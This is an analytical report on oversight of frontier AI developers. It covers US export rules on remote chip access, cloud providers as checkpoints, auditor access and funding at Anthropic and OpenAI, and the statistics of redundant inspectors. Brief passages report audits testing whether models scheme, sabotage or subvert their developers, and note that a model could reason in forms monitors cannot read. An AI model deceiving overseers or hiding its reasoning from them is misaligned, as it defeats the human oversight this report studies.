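In November 2026 BIS went much further, though for a narrower purpose than Egan and Heim had in mind. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but not from renting them in countries such as Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

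On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop this, saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency considers public comments. This one took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

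The rule applies first to hardware suppliers. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from restricted countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 24 arms-embargoed destinations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these destinations, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case. American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt from this control.

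The threshold is 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling the trillions of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, then multiplying by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting each step as two operations, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold, as would five racks of the newer GB200 system.

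TPP measures capacity, while Egan and Heim's threshold measures total work. At 40% of top speed, 758 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. The new threshold is therefore very low for frontier training, and a data centre can cross it by serving Chinese customers whose models are far from the frontier.

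#### The customer questions

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier has to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks mainly concern whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. This prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by renting through a subsidiary.

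The supplier also has to look beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers from other countries if they train models for a company from a restricted country or provide models to it. An operator also can't avoid the threshold by splitting the computing across connected sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Separate rentals from unrelated operators look harder to catch, because each operator could stay below 12 million.

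If a data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" in export law already includes awareness of a high probability, so ignoring obvious warning signs was already risky for a supplier. The presumption makes it risky to ignore a missing answer too.

This is nested oversight, because the chip supplier checks the data centre's checks and BIS can examine both. The supplier has power over the data centre before delivery because it can withhold the chips. But it also wants to make the sale, so it may prefer neat answers to accurate ones, and if nobody verifies the questionnaire, compliance would exist only on paper.

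#### Existing data centres and the 90 days

The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient in writing. Shifting responsibility to the operator is sensible because a chip seller can't easily monitor a foreign company's customers for years.

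Data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. To continue those services, they must have received the license by then, not just applied for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Mint reports that companies that ignore the deadline risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist.

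Some operators may have broken export controls before the rule was issued. BIS now says that a 2023 control already required a license when a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The requirement may surprise many of them, since BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was outside export controls (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

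That history also makes the rule legally vulnerable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for all of it. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. A court could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that power.

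#### The rule doesn't test models for safety

The rule controls who uses the computing, regardless of whether the model is safe. A Chinese company training a harmless translation model above the threshold could trigger the license requirement, while an American company training a dangerous model in Texas would not, partly because the company isn't restricted and the new data-centre control covers only facilities outside the United States.

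The only exemption based on purpose is for systems that just rank or recommend products, services or content. Even that exemption is uncertain. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to say these systems will also need a license after 90 days. The same document formally removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. BIS had already stopped enforcing the wider rule containing that control in 2025.

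The November rule still shows that the government is willing to make data centres identify their customers and to penalise them for serving prohibited ones. A safety rule could work in a similar way, but it would also need a safety standard and a way to judge whether a model met it. The November rule has no enforcement record yet. Mint reports that US officials will begin vetting chip owners in Malaysia over the following three months.

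### A supplier that is also an investor and a rival

The cloud providers best placed to stop frontier developers have often invested in them. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of that year, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. A provider that suspended a developer would lose cloud revenue and could also reduce the value of its stake in that developer.

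The size of the computing contracts makes this worse. A provider that has built data centres for one developer can't quickly find another tenant for them. The developer may be able to move some of its work, particularly if it already uses two clouds. In that case a suspension by one provider might not stop the model, so each provider may be reluctant to act first and lose the business.

Google rents computers to Anthropic and invests in it, and the investment could make Google too lenient. But Google also sells Gemini in competition with Claude, which could make it too intrusive. If Google suspended Anthropic over a safety concern, Anthropic could suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic might also refuse to show Google anything that would help it build a better model, including the test results and internal records that a safety check would need.

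These relationships drew the attention of competition authorities in the United States and Britain. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that some partnerships gave cloud companies rights over developers' decisions and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff were concerned with competition, but their findings also matter for safety because they show that a cloud provider with a commercial reason can negotiate for much more information than it would get by only renting out computing power.

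Giving providers less discretion would reduce both dangers. Under the November rule, a data centre above the threshold needs a license instead of deciding for itself whether a Chinese customer is dangerous. A safety rule that made providers wait for an evaluator's certificate would work similarly, and a developer could hardly blame a rival provider for obeying it. But nobody in the United States issues such certificates.

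### Would providers report too much?

Banking is a cautionary example of governments giving private companies this job. Banks must identify their customers and report transactions that might involve money laundering. A similar reporting duty for cloud providers could produce early warnings of dangerous training runs, but it could also produce many useless reports.

The economist Előd Takáts explained why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal but can't be certain. It pays a fine for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. At first, raising the fine encourages the bank to watch its customers and report the suspicious ones. If the fine rises too far, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and the government can no longer use its reports to decide what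 to investigate.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a report costs a bank $50 to file and the expected fine for missing a crime is $10,000. The bank will report any transaction with more than a 0.5% chance of being criminal, since $50 is 0.5% of $10,000. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 have a 30% chance of being criminal and the other 9,900 have a 0.1% chance. The bank reports only the 100, and investigators who have time for 100 cases find about 30 crimes.

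Now the government raises the fine to $100,000. The bank's cutoff falls to 0.05%, so it reports all 10,000 transactions, a hundred times as many as before. If the reports look alike and investigators choose 100 at random, they will find 0.4 crimes on average. This result depends heavily on investigators being unable to rank the reports, a problem that good software or more detailed reports could partly solve.

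Consistent with his model, Takáts found that American banks filed more reports as penalties rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This is suggestive, but prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, covered 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 reports in a year. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figure probably understates the reports' value, because the institute wanted lighter duties for its members and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

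However, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that more than 72% had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This means that the system as a whole is useful to investigators, but it doesn't show that the last million reports added anything, which is the question Takáts's model raises.

He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would report only when they had a reason. For cloud providers, the danger of over-reporting depends on whether they must report on training runs or on the use of hosted models. Over-reporting training runs would do little damage, because few companies can afford a frontier run and an agency could read a report on every one. But hosted models have vast numbers of users, and a provider facing a heavy fine for missing one case of misuse would have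 good reason to flag huge numbers of innocent conversations. The government would then get more private information and might be less able to find the dangerous users.

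## What do third-party auditors check, and does it matter who pays them?

If a cloud provider demanded an auditor's certificate before hosting a model, the certificate would be only as good as the auditor's access to the developer and freedom to report its findings. Developers currently control much of both, because they choose their auditors, negotiate what the auditors can see and publish, and sometimes pay them.

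### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors need more time and access, but readers have to take less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through a software interface, some with safeguards off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The company's statements are true, and its staff do what its documents say |
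| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' inner workings; samples of training logs; computing and incident records; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | The unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones, and the company isn't hiding anything |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, relevant internal messages and decisions as they happen; authority to look anywhere | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
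| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced visits, several separate teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's own tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff whether people follow the written policy. That would catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a whole training run kept secret, because the auditor would see only samples. At AAL-3, auditors could compare the computing power a company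 had used with the models it said it had trained.

An audit can also be accurate about what it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. The public version of a model may have strong safeguards while employees use a more capable version with fewer limits. The company may loosen a filter after the auditors leave, or protect its public service well but store the model's weights so carelessly that a thief could run the model without safeguards. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

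Until 2026 most outside assessments of frontier models stayed close to AAL-1. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Apollo Research, which specialises in models that covertly pursue their own goals, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. These tests help in deciding whether to release a particular model, but they reveal little about what the developer is doing with its other models.

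### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

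Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed text.

This is the top tier of a system that Anthropic is still developing. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic also plans to have Faculty, Accenture's AI business, test its models and safeguards.

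METR's arrangement seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its access is broad, and METR planned to use its own money. But AAL-3, as Brundage and colleagues define it, requires full access to the models, a commitment of several years and an oversight body that receives the unredacted report. The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal, because one of the best ways to catch a misbehaving model is to read its written reasoning, and a new architecture could let a model reason in a form that people can't read. An auditor who couldn't examine the architecture might have trouble judging whether that was happening, or explaining it to the public.

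Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and inevitably leave some unread. METR can't easily send more people, because it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and the team at Anthropic is already more than a tenth of the organisation. Six such teams, one for each company that signed the White House document, would take most of METR's staff.

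METR's record suggests that it will criticise Anthropic even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation. For a 2025 review, METR describes receiving internal documents and written answers and interviewing key employees. In May 2026, it reviewed another Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. The unfavourable review didn't end the relationship, though one episode can't establish how Anthropic would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

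The publication terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but the details that would help a competitor are often the ones an auditor needs to support a finding.

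### OpenAI's four agreements

The terms that OpenAI announced in November for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo's are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, as quoted by the commentator thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
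- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects what readers can judge.

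The rules about employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

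METR can set its own priorities, but only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and within the limits of the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. Transluce can work only with the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire is in an odd position for an auditor because, although it will publish some findings, it is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers understand and improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may hope for another offer of that size.

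Critics argue that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx objects that auditors lack access to Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what auditors have missed. *Mother Jones* makes a harsher version of the complaint, but its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

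OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to interview employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the most important safety claims.

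The critics are right that a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, particularly when Anthropic had given METR something close to it a month earlier. But a narrow assignment isn't necessarily bad. Six people testing four specific claims might reach firmer conclusions than they would by trying to understand a whole company. The larger problem is the list of approved interviewees, which may omit the employee with the most useful information because neither OpenAI's managers nor the auditors thought to include them.

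### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email account, which she had once needed for work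 and could not get the IT department to disconnect.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep its promise of embedded auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning and let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

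Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published detailed evidence, though it may have legal reasons not to. But the dismissals could weaken audits even if they were justified. An employee who hears that Korbak lost his job over how he spoke to METR may decide to speak to METR less, and Balesni said that former colleagues were already afraid. The three had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees can work with outside safety organisations. This would have little downside for OpenAI and would help auditors whichever side is telling the truth.

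### What the law requires

No US federal law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The companies pledged to monitor their systems, but CNBC found that nobody had settled how much access the promised auditors would get, whom they would report to or who would fund them. OpenAI can therefore describe its November agreements as support for the accord, as ITPro reports it did, without giving anyone the same access as an employee.

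State legislatures have started to write outside checks on AI into law. Illinois has SB 315, and California has two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both California laws, which mainly concern the auditors. Newsom left a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and what an adequate audit would involve, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

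Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the two laws, worries that without strong legal requirements companies will test their models only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, by contrast, says an organisation is more likely to do the minimum when it commissions an assessment because the law demands one, and that the assessor may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both problems could occur together, which is a reason for a law to specify the auditor's access and independence rather than just require an audit.

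The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to making outside evaluation a duty. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models and give them enough access to do it. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched properly and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Companies could use the second exception often while organisations like METR remain so small. The requirement also concerns evaluations of a model, so an outsider could carry one out without learning how the company makes decisions.

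### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Reuters reports that experts question the independence of evaluators chosen by Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators told Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. No experiment has tested whether this pressure distorts AI audits, but a very good one has tested the same question in audits of factories.

Since the 1990s the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants for two years. They randomly left about half under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other half, they changed the auditor's incentives in four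 ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some plants, without warning the auditor, and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false reports clustered just below the legal limit, as though auditors had decided to pass a plant and then chosen a believable number. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

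Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Those who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly on the plants in the new one. They had the same skills and equipment in both cases, so the incentives must have made the difference.

Emissions from plants under the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the normal spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. Owners had nothing to gain from polluting less as long as their auditors would report low emissions anyway. Once the regulator began to receive accurate numbers, a plant with very high emissions risked an expensive penalty.

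The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because plants got them all together. This makes the results hard to apply to AI, where reformers usually concentrate on payment. METR didn't accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it expected to cover its own costs at Anthropic. But both companies still chose METR, and no independent team repeats its work. If random assignment or the repeat measurements produced most of the improvement in Gujarat, changing who pays would achieve much less by itself.

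Repeating a measurement is also harder in AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on emissions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make AI test results informative outside the particular settings of the test. If a second team got a different answer, nobody could be sure whether the first team had been lenient or had just asked different questions. AI auditing would therefore need agreed tests before re-checks could expose dishonest auditors.

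#### Would more government inspections do the same?

Duflo and colleagues ran another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors to the plants they suspected. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong places. Inspectors who chose their own targets already tended to find the worst polluters, and the regulator reserved its heavy penalties mainly for those plants. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that inspections chosen at the regulator's discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Assigning auditors at random helped because plants could no longer choose their own, but assigning inspections at random kept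 inspectors from using what they knew. An AI regulator could reasonably assign auditors at random and still let them decide what to investigate.

### More testers can mean more leniency

Demand for audits is likely to create more auditors. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of AI models, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. More auditors would relieve the shortage, but would also give developers more choice over whom to hire.

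*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state required regular tests and let drivers choose which private garage did them. Garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. The state restricted prices, so garages could compete for drivers by being lenient rather than by charging less.

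The researchers didn't assign competitors to garages at random, so some other local difference could explain part of the pattern. But garages lost customers they failed, which fits the researchers' explanation well. AI auditors may be under more pressure than the garages, since a garage has thousands of other potential customers, while an auditor of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients. Auditors may also have a stronger reason to resist that pressure, because specialists in a small field would notice a dishonest report sooner than drivers notice a dishonest garage.

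### Inspecting the auditors

Public companies in the United States choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work. The board gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies, so no single company can threaten its income.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some of the auditors' home countries refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating their profits. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, because countries that kept inspectors out may have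 differed in other ways, but it suggests that inspection can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor.

It doesn't make them reliable, however. The board's inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But these auditors fell short even though they had detailed standards and decades of practice, and knew they might be inspected.

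In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Its staff had revised their work on those audits. An inspector of AI auditors would need to keep its choices secret, which could be difficult if it had only a handful of audits to choose from.

### How else could auditors get paid?

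Pooled funding would end direct payments from developers to auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop among agencies for the rating they wanted. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Anthropic also favours pooled or government money in the long run, but is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent.

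Raising the money shouldn't be the main obstacle. If audits at AAL-3 cost $5 million a year for each of six developers, the fund would need $30 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But donations can stop, and donors' opinions about AI risk could also influence an auditor. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports the accounting board, would be more dependable. Someone other than the developers would also have to choose the auditors, because developers could still avoid strict auditors even if they didn't pay them.

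Licensing is the most popular remedy with legislators. Under a plan from the nonprofit Fathom, the government would license independent verification organisations to check developers against safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, includes a version of this plan. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, auditors who depend on a few large developers for revenue would start "rubber-stamping".

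Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors and lets the government revoke the licences of dishonest ones. But Gujarat's auditors had the regulator's approval and New York's garages had state licences, and many were lenient anyway. Licensing did little when the customer chose the tester and nobody repeated enough of the tests. The FRONTIER Act's supporters would have a stronger case if the licensing body also assigned auditors and re-checked their work.

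Insurers have a different incentive, because an insurer that inspects a developer and then covers its losses pays for losses caused by problems it missed. Since 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has sent engineers to examine the boilers it insures. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers in many industries act as private regulators by setting conditions and charging careless customers more. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) replies that insurers often do little to make customers safer, since they can protect themselves more cheaply by raising prices or excluding a risk.

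Exclusions are already a problem for AI, because insurers are asking to leave AI risks out of their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require any frontier developer that sells to the government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Insurers also have little experience with pricing rare disasters, and they compete for customers, so a lenient insurer could win business for years before its first large claim.

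Insurers also limit what they will pay. If a policy covers up to $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss, so it has no more financial reason to prevent that accident than one costing $500 million. Insurance could therefore make inspectors careful about fairly common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, but much less careful about the catastrophes that worry people most.

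## How much does another check reduce the chance of a miss?

Even an honest auditor with good access will miss some violations. How much a second inspector helps depends mostly on whether the two miss the same violations.

### Three unreliable inspectors

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued against government reformers, who have often treated two agencies doing one job as waste. He borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineers, who had learned that a machine can be more reliable than its parts. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the engineers' idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was considering how to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

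Jonathan Bendor developed Landau's argument in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. The website Farnam Street quotes his example of a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop the car. If each circuit fails one time in ten and neither affects the other, they will fail together one time in a hundred.

Suppose developers commit 1,000 violations and each of three inspectors misses 20% of them. The first inspector misses 200. If the inspectors' misses are independent, the second misses 40 of those 200, and the third misses 8 of those 40. In general, *n* independent inspectors who each miss a fraction *p* of violations together miss *p*ⁿ, which here is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each inspector adds less than the one before, since the second catches 160 new violations and the third only 32.

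A second check can also expose a mistake in the first. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), which applies Landau's ideas to buying weapons, points out that the people running a single project won't necessarily know that they have made an error. If two inspectors disagree about a model, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can investigate.

This assumes that the second inspector would catch the same share of the 200 violations the first one missed as of the full 1,000. But violations that escaped one competent inspector are probably harder to spot than average.

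### When one cause defeats every check

Downer uses two cases to show why engineers can't simply multiply failure rates together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because they had all flown through the same cloud of volcanic ash. The airline industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software produced a number too big for them to handle.

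Systems with differently designed backups are safer than those with identical copies, but less safe than they would be if the versions failed independently, according to Downer's summary of the research. Knight and Leveson ran an experiment in the 1980s to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

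The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put common-cause failure into the calculation. It divides each inspector's misses into two groups. A fraction, β (beta), comes from a cause that affects everyone, and the rest are that inspector's own. The chance that all *n* inspectors miss a violation is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose a quarter of each inspector's misses are shared. The first term is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, however many inspectors there are, because every inspector misses when the shared cause operates. The second term covers the other three-quarters, which are independent, so three inspectors give (0.75 × 0.2)³, or about 0.3%. The total is 5.3%, nearly seven times the 0.8% we would get if all misses were independent.

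| Inspectors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a quarter of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5.1% |

A fourth inspector would barely lower the miss rate here, and even a hundred couldn't bring it below 5%. Halving the shared fraction for the original three would bring it down to 3%. A government that can fund only one improvement should therefore usually make the existing inspectors less alike.

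The figure of one quarter is invented, and the model is crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software, explains that the model leaves out cases where more than one member of a group fails but not all do. For example, it can't represent a blind spot that two inspectors share because they trained together but the third doesn't have. It also assumes that inspectors work as hard alongside others as they would alone. And it treats violations as accidents, whereas a developer that wanted to hide something would look for a weakness that all the inspectors shared.

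The model also leaves out differences in difficulty. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, showed that when some conditions are harder for every component, components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If half of all violations are easy and half are hard, and each inspector misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, each still misses 20% overall. But two inspectors will both miss 6.3% of violations instead of 4%, even if they never share a document or speak to each other.

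Littlewood's more encouraging result is that deliberately different components can, in theory, do better than independent ones. If the violations that are hard for one inspector are easy for the other, both will miss only 5% × 35%, or about 1.8%. A biology expert and a hacking expert might come close to this when checking a model that poses both dangers, provided each also checks the other's subject.

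### How many objections should stop a release?

Inspectors also object to models that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose each inspector objects to 10% of such models, and that misses and false alarms are all independent. The overall rates of misses and false alarms then depend on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector alone | 10% | 20% |
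| Any one of three can stop it | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three must object | 0.1% | 48.8% |

When any one inspector has a veto, a sound model gets through only if all three approve it, which happens 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the time. If blocking a model takes two objections, a false alarm occurs when exactly two inspectors object by mistake (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%). A violation gets through when exactly two inspectors miss it (9.6%) or all three do (0.8%).

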